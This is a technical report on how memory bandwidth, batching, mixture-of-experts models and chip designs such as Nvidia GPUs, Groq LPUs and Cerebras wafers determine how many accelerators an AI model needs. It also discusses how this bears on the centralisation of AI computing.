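# AI chip design, the need for large computing arrays, and what chip policy does to centralisation

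## What decides how large an AI computing system must be

An AI computing system consists of accelerators, the memory that supplies their data and the links that join them. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or one of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Systems range from a single chip in a phone to a campus with hundreds of thousands of accelerators that draws as much electricity as a city. A local device is a computer that its user owns and runs, from a phone to an office workstation. An array is a group of accelerators linked closely enough to work on one model together. Governments now restrict some of these chips and subsidise others, and the effect of such a policy depends on why some systems are so large.

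### Models and the two phases of running them

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with text. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Training sets the parameters, and inference runs the finished model to produce output. The calculations here use two reference models. Model A has 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each, so it occupies 70 gigabytes (GB), and processing each token uses all of them. Model B has 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, or 500 GB, but processing any one token uses only about 32 billion of them, or 16 GB.

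Training a leading AI model takes an array of chips, whichever chip is used. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to perform the operations used to train xAI's Grok 4, and would probably lack the memory to do it. xAI used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's flagship accelerator of 2022. With chips ten times as fast, it would still have had to connect about 10,000 of them.

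A single inference request is a far smaller job than training, and its two phases are limited by different parts of the hardware. During prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt at once. Each parameter fetched from memory is used for every token of the prompt, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. During decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it, and the chip has to fetch all the parameters in use again for every token. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, therefore class decode as limited by memory. In the Qwen3 model, according to *FengHuang* (2025), decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill.

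Besides the model's parameters, memory must hold a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token of a conversation so that the chip need not compute them again. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculated the cache's size for Llama 3 70B, which has as many parameters as Model A. With 16-bit numbers, the cache takes 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000. One very long conversation can therefore need more than half as much memory as Model A's 70 GB of parameters, and each additional user needs a separate cache.

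### Why moving data often costs more than arithmetic

*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a 1.6-terabyte model running on 20 H100s. Generating one token takes 3.2 trillion operations, an addition and a multiplication for each parameter. The 20 chips can do those operations in about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the parameters from memory takes 27 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore busy only about 0.2% of the time, and communication between the chips lowers this further.

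Operators get around this by processing many requests together in a batch, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all. On the example's figures, an H100 can do about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but a single request needs only two for each byte. About 500 requests would have to share each reading before arithmetic became the limit. A company with thousands of simultaneous users can fill such a batch, whereas a chip serving one person, however good it is, has to read all the parameters for that person alone.

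Batching users together helps only up to a point, because they share the model's parameters but each has a separate cache. As Patel and Singh point out, the part of decode that reads the cache stays limited by memory at any batch size. Arithmetic usually limits prefill and memory usually limits decode, but there are exceptions to both. *SPAD* (2025), a study of chips specialised for one phase or the other, shows that large batches push decode towards the arithmetic limit, and very short or very long prompts push prefill towards the memory limit.

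Moving data also uses energy. Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch 64 bits from memory outside the chip, compared with a few picojoules for one arithmetic operation. These figures are for older chips, of roughly the 45-nanometre generation, and the gap depends heavily on the kind of memory.

AI systems use three main kinds of memory. SRAM sits on the processor chip and is the fastest, but it holds little per unit of area. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies beside the processor. Ordinary DRAM comes in separate modules and is cheaper and slower. DDR5 is the type common in servers, and LPDDR5 is a low-power version. The table uses rough figures from Ma and Patterson, except in the last column, which is power divided by speed.

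| Memory | Capacity | Reading speed | Power | Energy per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 40 W | about 24 pJ |
| One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 W | about 235 pJ |
| One LPDDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 3 W | about 59 pJ |

For 64 bits, that comes to nearly 1,900 picojoules with DDR5, which is within the old range, but only about 200 with HBM. HBM has therefore closed much, but not all, of the energy gap. But Ma and Patterson found that the price of HBM per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while the price of the older DDR4 roughly halved between 2022 and 2025.

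SRAM would remove most of the waiting if a model fitted into it. Two chip companies, Cerebras and Groq, built processors that relied on SRAM alone, but language models became too large for them, and both companies later added external DRAM. In December 2026 Amazon offered a preview of a system that runs prefill on its existing Trainium3 chip and decode on a new SRAM chip. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports Amazon's own figures of up to 2,200 tokens a second from its Ergo model, compared with a little over 400 on Trainium3 alone.

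The imbalance is old. According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold (for 64-bit numbers) between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth, the bytes per second a chip can read from memory, rose only 17-fold.

### Links, experts and smaller numbers

When a model does not fit into one accelerator's memory, several accelerators have to share it and exchange data over an interconnect. Before large language models, inference in data centres usually ran on one chip. Ma and Patterson observe that it now often takes several, and that the delay of each message matters more than how much data the links can carry, because decode sends small messages very often. Manufacturers therefore pack the chips close together. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI, its processors draw over 100 kilowatts, about ten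 times the load of an ordinary data-centre rack. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so the rack needs liquid cooling and a building designed for it.

A mixture-of-experts model, such as Model B, divides many of its parameters into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. This reduces the amount of data read from memory per token, but all the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may require any of them. Model B takes seven times as much memory as Model A but reads less than a quarter as much per token. For a single user, that suits a machine with plenty of slow memory well. The advantage shrinks in a batch because different requests use different experts.

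Quantisation stores the parameters with fewer bits, which reduces both the memory they take up and the amount of data that must be read. The same 70 billion parameters take 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4. Patel and Singh describe methods that use as few as three or four bits with little loss of accuracy. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* traces the common formats from 32 bits down to 8 or 4 and says there is little or no room to go lower, so quantisation will not save much more.

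Inference depends so much on memory and links that a chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to its usefulness for that work. Epoch AI now publishes an index that combines arithmetic speed, memory and links for a workload typical of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps). By this index, inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in one year, while arithmetic capacity alone grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). One GB300, a recent Nvidia accelerator, has the inference capacity of eight older H200s by the same index. However, these figures are calculated rather than measured. In a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half of the calculated throughput, according to the Russian press report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

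### Four senses of centralisation

People who call AI computing "centralised" may mean any of four things.

- **Where the machines stand.** Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States, by the customs-based estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.
- **Who owns them.** Amazon owns the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, whose user is the AI company Anthropic.
- **Who supplies the chips.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them.
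- **Who controls the models.** A developer that keeps its parameters secret can change or withdraw a model for every user at once, on whatever machines it runs.

Computing can be dispersed in some respects and concentrated in others. An office may own a workstation, keep it on site and use it to run an open-weight model, that is, one whose parameters anyone can download. The workstation's processor may still come from TSMC's factories, and the next version of the model will appear only if its developer chooses to release one. But no one can withdraw the copy the office already has, so a little control over the model has passed to the user. Conversely, a single very large site can serve several users. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, has one owner, SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users, among them SpaceXAI's competitor Anthropic.

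A policy that reduces one kind of centralisation may therefore leave the others unchanged or increase them. For instance, a subsidy for desktop AI machines would spread the hardware more widely but send more orders to the same factory.

### The present scale

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, counting machines as one system only if they are on a single campus. In the leading systems, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so total performance rose about 2.5-fold a year. Power demand doubled every year. At the start of 2019 the largest system by chip count was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 accelerators. By March 2025 it was xAI's first Colossus, with 200,000 chips and a demand of about 300 megawatts (MW). The data cover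 only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity, but the largest machines are unlikely to have been missed, and the upward trend is not in doubt. Although chips improved, the leading systems did not get smaller, because their owners also bought more chips.

Growth has since sped up. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. In November 2026 New Carlisle was the largest site by power, at an estimated 1,037 MW for the computing hardware alone, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The site estimates come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, which relies on satellite images, permits and company statements. It puts about 80% of its estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so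 the order of the top two could easily be wrong. Epoch AI still ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

### What chip design forces, and what it does not

Operators divide a site of that size among users and tasks, rather than running it as one array for one model. Judging a chip or a chip policy requires knowing how much of the scale comes from chip design and how much from model size or economics.

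Model size alone explains little of how large a computing system must be. An accelerator with eight of the HBM4 stacks in the table would have 384 GB of memory, so two could hold Model B's parameters. Training needs a million chips, or a large fraction of that, because a company wants the result in months. Serving millions of people also needs that many, and batching gives an advantage to operators who can combine many requests. Operators can put the machines wherever power is available, even far from users, because distance adds little to the response time. By Epoch AI's estimate, a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a long answer takes around ten seconds to generate.

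Chip design mainly affects the minimum size of system needed to run a given model at a useful speed, which may be a laptop, a rack or a room full of racks. This minimum is higher for chips with very fast but small memories than for chips with larger, slower ones. Design also has some influence on larger systems, through the links that let thousands of chips train a model together and through the heat the racks produce. It is harder to say how much of the pull towards large data centres would remain if chips for local devices became much better, because batching many users' requests together would still favour shared hardware.

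The first question is therefore how many chips a model needs, because everything else depends on the answer. This includes which chip designs can run a model alone and which must be linked to many other chips. The second is energy per token, since a local device that wastes power is a weak alternative to a shared array. The third is how much traffic training creates, which determines whether distant sites can share the work. The fourth is how much dependence on suppliers remains once the machines are spread out. These answers help in judging the policies, starting with limits on single chips, then limits on whole arrays, and finally public spending and technical standards.

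## Working out how many chips a model needs

Three figures from a chip's data sheet are enough for a first estimate: memory capacity, memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed. Capacity sets the smallest number of chips that can hold the model. Bandwidth limits how fast the model can run for one user. The ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth determines how many users must share the chips to keep them busy.

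The example chip here is the H100. NVIDIA lists 80 GB of memory, 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth and 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The last figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which half the numbers in a calculation are zero and the chip skips them. Few operators seem to use it, so the figure used here is half that, 1,979 trillion.

### Step 1: capacity

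chips ≥ (bytes of parameters + bytes of conversation memory) ÷ memory per chip

Model A's parameters take 70 GB, which leaves 10 GB of an H100 for conversations, that is, for the key-value cache. An online textbook chapter, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, gives the formula for the cache:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

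The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the heads are parallel sets of keys and values. Llama 3 70B, the same size as Model A, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, that makes 328 kilobytes (KB) per token. The spare 10 GB therefore holds about 30,000 tokens, enough for one long document or seven conversations of about 4,000 tokens each.

Even this is optimistic, because serving software keeps some memory free for its own work. The benchmark set-ups in Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* (late 2026) typically let the software use 92% to 95% of each chip's memory. At 92%, an H100 holding Model A has room for only 11,000 tokens of conversation. In practice, then, Model A needs two chips, which leave up to 90 GB for conversations.

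Model B takes up 500 GB and each H100 has 80 GB of memory, so it needs at least seven H100s (500 / 80 = 6.25). Manufacturers sell these chips in servers of four or eight, so in practice it needs eight. The H100 can't do 4-bit arithmetic, but it can store parameters at 4 bits and convert them to a longer format as it uses them, so this still saves memory.

The number of conversations that fit in the remaining 140 GB depends heavily on the model's design. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the cache per token in three models. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 KB and Qwen-2.5 72B needs 328 KB, but DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs only 70 KB because it compresses the keys and values before storing them. With V3's method, Model B could keep up to 2 million tokens of conversation on eight H100s. DeepSeek has since shrunk the cache further, and according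 to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the V4 models' cache at a length of 1 million tokens is about 2% of the size that a common design would need. Such changes to a model's design reduce the number of chips it needs, even when the chips stay the same.

### Step 2: speed for one user

tokens per second ≤ total memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For Model A on one H100, 3,350 GB/s divided by 70 GB gives about 48 tokens per second. If several chips each read an equal share of the 70 GB, their bandwidths add up.

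| Model and chips | Memory left for conversations | Ceiling for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, one H100 | 10 GB | 48 tokens/s |
| Model A, two H100s | 90 GB | 96 tokens/s |
| Model B, seven H100s | 60 GB | about 1,470 tokens/s |
| Model B, eight H100s | 140 GB | about 1,680 tokens/s |

Model B is so much faster because its chips read only 16 GB for each token, and because it needs more chips in any case. The table leaves out the cache, which the chips must also read for every token. A 128,000-token conversation adds about 42 GB to each read, which lowers Model A's ceiling on two chips from 96 tokens per second to about 60.

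Communication delays between chips also keep Model B from reaching its ceilings. Chips that share a model exchange results several times per token, and each exchange has a minimum delay. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives 30 microseconds for one common method on a server of eight H100s. At that delay, a model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer would spend 3.6 milliseconds per token on exchanges. This would keep its speed below 280 tokens per second even if reading the memory took no time. Faster methods of exchange exist, but beyond a certain number, more chips still do little to increase the speed for a single user.

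Operators can get past the reading limit with speculative decoding. A small helper model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one reading. The gain depends on how many of the drafted tokens are right.

### Step 3: keeping the chip busy

A chip is in full use when its arithmetic takes as long as its reading. Call the number of parameters P, the number of requests in the batch B, the operations per second F, the bytes per parameter b and the bandwidth W. Each parameter needs two operations per request, so the arithmetic for one step takes 2 × P × B ÷ F seconds. Reading the parameters takes P × b ÷ W seconds, whatever the size of the batch. Setting the two equal removes P and gives the break-even batch:

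B = F × b ÷ (2 × W)

For the H100 at 8 bits, the break-even batch is 1,979 trillion × 1 ÷ (2 × 3.35 trillion), or about 295. *How fast can an LLM go?* reaches the same number. The earlier estimate of about 500 requests was higher because it assumed an arithmetic speed closer to the one with sparsity. The formula doesn't include the size of the model. It also doesn't include the number of chips, because adding chips raises F and W together. Storing the parameters in fewer bits lowers the break-even batch if the arithmetic stays the same. For one of Google's TPUs, *How To Scale Your Model* gives a break-even batch of 240 with 16-bit parameters and 120 with 8-bit parameters.

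Step 1 determines whether a batch of that size fits. The next table applies the textbook's formulas to Model A, with 4,096-token conversations and every chip's memory full.

| H100s | Conversations that fit | Output per chip, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | about 300 tokens/s |
| 2 | 67 | about 1,400 tokens/s |
| 4 | 186 | about 1,950 tokens/s |
| 8 | 424 | about 2,120 tokens/s |

Each user gets 40 to 42 tokens per second in every row, because an H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. The share of memory that the parameters occupy falls from 88% on one chip to 11% on eight. Going from one chip to two raises the output of each chip almost fivefold, but going from four to eight adds only 9%. For a model like this one, which uses all its parameters for every token, nearly all the gains from pooling users come within a single server.

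Real systems fall short of these ceilings. *How fast can an LLM go?* compared similar calculations with public benchmarks and found that most configurations reached 20% to 50% of the theoretical figure. The break-even batch size is also not a sharp threshold, and somewhat larger batches still help a little.

Large caches can make the threshold almost irrelevant. In the textbook's example, the older model Llama 2 13B runs on eight TPUs. If memory were unlimited, increasing the number of conversations from 16 to 240 would raise total output only from 788 to 964 tokens per second, because the chips would spend nearly all their time reading caches. With caches a fifth as large, the same increase would roughly double output, from about 2,200 to 4,500 tokens per second.

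### Why experts raise the number

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so each expert receives on average one thirty-second of the batch. For every expert to have 295 tokens, about 9,400 requests must be in progress at once.

*MoE Decoding Is Two Different Workloads* explains a smaller example from ByteDance's *MegaScale-Infer* paper. An Nvidia A100 working with 16-bit numbers needs a batch of 156 requests to reach its peak arithmetic speed. But Mixtral 8x22B uses 2 of its 8 experts per token, so each expert gets an average of 39 of the 156 tokens, and the expert layers run at 25% of that peak.

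As a rule of thumb, *token economics* (2026) estimates the number of requests by multiplying the model's ratio of total to active parameters by about 300. Its example gives only 2,400 requests for DeepSeek because it assumes that 32 of the 256 experts are active. The correct number is 8, which gives 9,600 requests. Model B has a ratio of about 31, which would mean about 9,200 requests on H100s at 8 bits, or half as many with its parameters stored at 4 bits.

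Whether an operator can find that many requests depends on its traffic. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026) works with a batch of about 2,000 requests, which yields some 128,000 tokens per second from one rack. It concludes that any serious provider can reach this level, which is roughly a thousandth of the worldwide traffic of Google's Gemini. At the same speed per request, 9,400 requests would yield about 600,000 tokens per second, or half a percent of Gemini's traffic. Large providers have that much traffic, but a hospital or a city administration does not. If a model writes for each person for ten minutes a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, it would take about 1.35 million people to fill the 9,400 places in the batch. Agents change this calculation, since one that works around the clock fills a place by itself.

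### DeepSeek's arrays

DeepSeek has published enough about its own service to check the method. V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token, and at 8 bits per parameter they need nine 80-GB chips. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a far larger installation, built from H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The smallest unit had 32 chips for prefill and 320 for decode. Each chip in the decode unit held a single expert. The ordinary experts took up 256 chips, and the other 64 held copies of the busiest ones and of a shared expert that every token uses.

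Each expert usually had at most 256 tokens to process at a time, and memory was still the bottleneck, which agrees well with the calculated break-even of 295. The 256-token figure also implies up to about 8,200 requests in progress across the unit, or only 26 per chip. It does not support the claim in *token economics* that operators usually run at two to three times the break-even point.

The size of the array is harder to explain. The capacity formula gives about 43 H800s for nine chips' worth of parameters plus 9,400 conversations of 4,096 tokens, and about 145 if the conversations are four times as long. DeepSeek's first unit was much larger than that, and the company later reduced it. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports a decode unit of 144 chips, each holding two ordinary experts and the shared expert. The match between 144 and 145 is partly luck,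 because the estimate depends on conversation length. DeepSeek's own explanation, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, is that using 8 of 256 experts "necessitates an extremely large overall batch size".

Other engineers have used fewer chips. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism on 96 H100 GPUs* (2025) reports matching the performance of DeepSeek's system with 12 servers, at 22,300 output tokens per second per server. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) describes a different model, whose decode unit takes 32 chips and is designed so that one group of chips reads the caches while another runs the experts. The size of the array therefore depends partly on how engineers design the model and its software.

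### How links limit the array

Spreading experts over many chips creates traffic, because in every layer each token must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. Zhao and colleagues calculated how long this takes for V3 with one expert per chip, 32 tokens per chip and a network connection of 50 GB/s. Sending the data for one layer takes 121 microseconds. The system works on two half-batches in turn, so each layer needs twice that, and 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. With the 900 GB/s links inside an NVL72 rack, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1,200 tokens per second, which Zhao and colleagues call purely theoretical.

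Network traffic grows with batch size. At 295 tokens per expert instead of 32, the slower network would limit each user to about 7 tokens per second, which is near reading speed and far too slow for an agent. An operator with ordinary network links must therefore choose between using the chips fully and giving users a tolerable speed.

*DeepSeek-V4* gives a simple test for whether links are fast enough. For the larger V4 model, each GB/s of link bandwidth is enough for 6.1 trillion operations per second, and bandwidth beyond that brings little benefit. An H100 at full speed would need about 320 GB/s. The links inside its server provide that, but a 50 GB/s connection between servers does not. So an economical array for a mixture-of-experts model works best within one server or rack, and the number of chips a manufacturer can join with fast links matters as much as the speed of each chip.

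### A deployment from 2026

LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes serving DeepSeek's successor model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and 384 experts per layer, on Nvidia's H20. The H20 does arithmetic much more slowly than the H100 but has fast memory, with 141 GB in the version used for decode. One server with eight of these chips can hold the model, but it has room for only one user at a conversation length of 1 million tokens. Two servers can serve four such users, or 16 at a quarter of that length.

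To serve many people, the engineers used groups of 16 or 32 chips. At several of the busier settings, the group of 16 produced 3.6% to 20% more output per chip because more of the traffic between experts stayed inside each server. But the group of 32 had memory for twice as many long conversations per chip, which was the reason to double the array despite some loss of efficiency.

Step 3 helps explain why such small groups suffice. LMSYS compares the H20 with Nvidia's much newer B300, which has about 46 times the arithmetic speed at the precisions used but only 1.67 times the bandwidth. If both chips store parameters at 4 bits, the break-even formula gives the B300 a batch about 27 times as large as the H20 needs to be fully busy. A chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory therefore needs far fewer users to be fully busy.

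More powerful chips can also work in small groups if they have enough memory and fast links. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tested the same model on a rack of 72 GB300s. Engineers widened the decode group from 8 chips to 16 and raised simultaneous requests from 16,384 to 21,504, and output improved. On B300 servers, by contrast, narrowing the group from 8 chips to 4 contributed to an improvement. The Artificial Analysis set-ups include a lighter model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, with only 4 or 8 chips for decode. The 4-chip version allows up to 1,023 requests per chip.

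Between 2024 and 2026, the arrays in these published examples shrank from hundreds of chips to a few dozen or fewer, although the models and chips differ too much for an exact comparison. An organisation can buy a smaller array more easily, but it still needs enough users to generate thousands of simultaneous requests if it is to use the chips fully. Four Vera Rubin chips, for example, may serve about 4,000 requests at once.

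### Necessary and economical arrays

An array is necessary if the model would not fit, or would run too slowly to be useful, on fewer chips. It is economical if fewer chips could do the job but at a higher cost per token. V3 needs far fewer chips than the number that is economical for a large service. vLLM's *DeepSeek V3*, a guide from the makers of widely used serving software, uses one server with eight H200s by default. Zhao and colleagues mention a server costing about $10,000, with a consumer graphics card, that runs the complete model at nearly 20 tokens per second for one user. DeepSeek's first decode unit had 320 chips, which was economical for a company with millions of users but not necessary to run V3.

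The cost difference can decide who stays in business. Patel and Nishball estimated in *Groq Inference Tokenomics* (2024) that a provider running the older model Mixtral 8x7B unmodified needed batches of at least 64 to make a profit in early 2024, when several companies were selling access to it. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) says that a provider needs several servers to host a large mixture-of-experts model effectively. This is true for a provider that competes on price, but not for an office that wants to keep its documents in the building and accepts a higher cost per token.

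Sometimes one extra chip lets a model handle far more requests at once. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B on one GPU and could batch no more than 64 requests, because the parameters took up most of the memory. With two GPUs they could batch 2,048, and used less energy in total. DeepSeek's R1 model did not fully use a server with eight B200s even at the largest batch that fitted, so one server could run R1 but was too small to run it at the lowest cost.

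### Common errors in sizing

Most mistaken estimates come from applying the wrong figure to a step.

- Total parameters give the wrong speed for a single user. Dividing the bandwidth of eight H100s by Model B's full 500 GB suggests 54 tokens per second, about a thirtieth of the real ceiling. The opposite mistake is to size the memory by the active parameters, which makes Model B appear to fit in a 16-GB laptop. In a large batch, the total does become the right figure for reading as well, because the requests between them use nearly every expert.
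- Leaving out conversation memory makes arrays look too small. Model A fits on one H100 on paper, but a single conversation of 128,000 tokens would need four times the space that is left.
- Peak arithmetic speed exaggerates what a chip can do for one user. Dividing the H100's 1,979 trillion operations by the 140 billion that Model A needs per token gives about 14,000 tokens per second, when memory allows 48. Comparisons between chips go wrong in the same way. For a single user of V4-Pro, LMSYS measured up to 271 tokens per second on the H20 server and cites 384 on B300s, so a 46-fold advantage in arithmetic produced a 1.4-fold advantage in speed.

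## Chips that need many others beside them

Some chip designs require an array because each chip can hold only a small part of a model. With other designs, a few chips can hold the whole model, and larger arrays are used only to save money or for training.

### Groq's chips

Groq, which former Google engineers founded in 2016, designed a processor without external memory and called it a language processing unit (LPU). An array of LPUs holds all of a model's parameters in SRAM. A compiler, the program that turns the model into instructions for the chips, divides the model into stages, assigns each stage to a group of chips, and sets in advance the clock cycle at which each piece of data will move. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* compares the result to an assembly line, because the parameters stay in place and only intermediate results move. No chip waits for slow memory, so the array generates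 tokens quickly. But each chip stores very little, so the number of chips needed grows in proportion to the model's size.

Groq chose this design when models were small. BERT, the standard language model of the early 2020s, had 110 million parameters, which according to XPU.pub's *What the Heck is a Groq?* fitted comfortably into one Groq server with eight chips. By February 2024 models were far larger, but each chip still had only 230 MB of SRAM. Patel and Nishball counted 576 chips, in eight racks of nine servers, serving Mixtral 8x7B. The same model fitted on one H100 for small batches and on two for large ones.

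The chip count exaggerates the difference in cost, because Groq's LPUs were made with a cheaper process and needed no HBM. Patel and Nishball estimated that LPUs cost less in materials per token than Nvidia's chips when each user wanted very fast answers. For bulk service, Nvidia's chips did about ten times better per dollar.

Nvidia has since licensed the technology, and its own version, the Groq 3 LPX rack, went into full production in August 2026. NVIDIA lists 256 LPUs per rack, each with 500 MB of SRAM that it can read at 150 TB/s. The capacity formula gives:

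- Model A: 70 GB ÷ 0.5 GB = 140 chips, a little over half a rack
- Model B: 500 GB ÷ 0.5 GB = 1,000 chips, or four racks

With the 2024 chip, the numbers would have been 305 and about 2,200.

In return for using so many chips, the user gets faster output. An LPU reads all 500 MB of its memory in 3.3 microseconds. If 140 of them did so one after another, Model A would produce a token every 0.47 milliseconds, or about 2,100 per second, compared with 48 on one H100. Delays on the links between chips lower that figure, while running several chips in parallel on the same stage raises it. On a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, LPX reached 3,400 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context, which Nvidia describes as four times the speed of the nearest alternative. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that Nvidia measured its result on a private test system, while the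 results for the alternatives came from services in public use.

Even one user of Model A needs 140 LPUs, so the need to pool users doesn't explain the size of the array. Better software can lower that minimum only by making the model smaller or moving part of it elsewhere. An LPU performs 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its break-even batch is 1,200 trillion ÷ (2 × 150 trillion), or 4 requests, against 295 for the H100. Each stage of the assembly line needs its own four requests, so a full array still serves a fair number of people.

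### Why Nvidia puts LPUs beside GPUs

An array that has only SRAM is least suited to long conversations. Model A's cache for 128,000 tokens takes about 43 GB, which would fill another 86 LPUs for a single user.

Nvidia therefore splits every layer of the model between LPUs and GPUs. Attention, the step that uses information from earlier tokens, needs the cache, so it runs on GPUs with plenty of HBM. The feed-forward step, which includes the experts, uses only fixed parameters and runs on the LPUs. According to Nvidia, for every token the GPUs compute attention and send a small intermediate result to the LPUs, which run the experts and send their output back. The GPUs also do all the prefill.

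The feed-forward parameters make up 95% to 99% of the models that StorageReview examined, so most of the model still has to fit in SRAM. But they don't take up more memory as the conversation grows, so the number of LPX racks depends only on the model. Kimi K2.5, which is about the size of Model B, has 1.02 trillion feed-forward parameters at 4 bits each. These take 510 GB, which just fits into the 512 GB of four racks. StorageReview estimates that DeepSeek's R1 needs roughly five racks, but its 669 billion feed-forward parameters take 669 GB at one byte each. That is slightly more than the 640 GB in five racks, so it would need a sixth.

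A smaller number of LPUs can also be useful in speculative decoding, where they can run the small helper model while GPUs run the large one. A tray of eight LPUs has 4 GB of SRAM, and a helper model needs one or a few trays. According to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, Nvidia has suggested that Groq chips could make up as much as 25% of an installation.

Pairing the chips solves the problem of long conversations, but it increases the minimum size of an installation. A buyer who wants Model B at LPX speed needs GPUs in addition to four LPX racks.

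### Cerebras' wafers

Factories make chips on round slices of silicon called wafers, and normally cut each wafer into many chips. Cerebras makes one chip, 21.5 centimetres on each side, from a whole wafer. It consists of 84 identical blocks, with wiring across the gaps where a saw would usually cut. Defects are inevitable over such a large area, so the current chip, the WSE-3, has 970,000 small cores but uses only 900,000 and routes data around the rest. It has 44 GB of SRAM, as much as 88 LPUs.

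Model A's parameters need two wafers (70 / 44 = 1.6) and Model B's need twelve (500 / 44 = 11.4). *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that Cerebras ran Llama 3 70B on four wafers. The formula also gives four for that model with 16-bit parameters.

Putting so much memory on one piece of silicon removes the links that 88 separate chips would need, which avoids much of the delay and energy use of moving data. It also lets each expert fit entirely on one wafer. In *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) expect the company's newest system, the CS-4, to give each user nearly 4,000 tokens per second on leading models. They estimate that Nvidia's previous generation of GPUs, Blackwell, gives each user about 100 tokens per second when serving a reasonable number of users.

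Memory capacity remains a problem and is unlikely to improve soon. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, so the WSE-3 has only 10% more SRAM than its predecessor despite using a newer manufacturing process. The CS-4 runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed but still has 44 GB of SRAM.

The connections between wafers are also weak. The 84 blocks must be identical, so a link circuit added at the edge would also have to appear in every inner block, where it would waste space. A CS-4 wafer can exchange about 300 GB/s with the outside. By the test in *DeepSeek-V4*, it would need about 5,100 GB/s to spread experts over several wafers at its full arithmetic speed of about 31,000 trillion operations per second, without sparsity. Engineers instead divide the model by layers and pass only small intermediate results between wafers. Each transfer takes two or three microseconds, so twelve of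 them add little to the 250 microseconds per token at 4,000 tokens per second.

Such a chain stays busy only if each wafer has at least one request in progress, and the caches of all these requests must fit in the same SRAM as the parameters. In a sample of about 432,000 requests from coding agents, Xie and colleagues found a median length of 96,300 tokens. Even with DeepSeek-V3's compact cache of 70 KB per token, a request of that length needs 6.7 GB of cache. Model B then needs 14 wafers rather than 12, because 14 requests add 94 GB to its 500 GB of parameters.

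Xie and colleagues calculate that running DeepSeek V4 Pro with its full context of 1 million tokens requires a minimum of about 20 wafers, or 40 for 256 simultaneous requests. They estimate that a buyer must spend more than $20 million and provide 1 MW of power before the system can produce anything.

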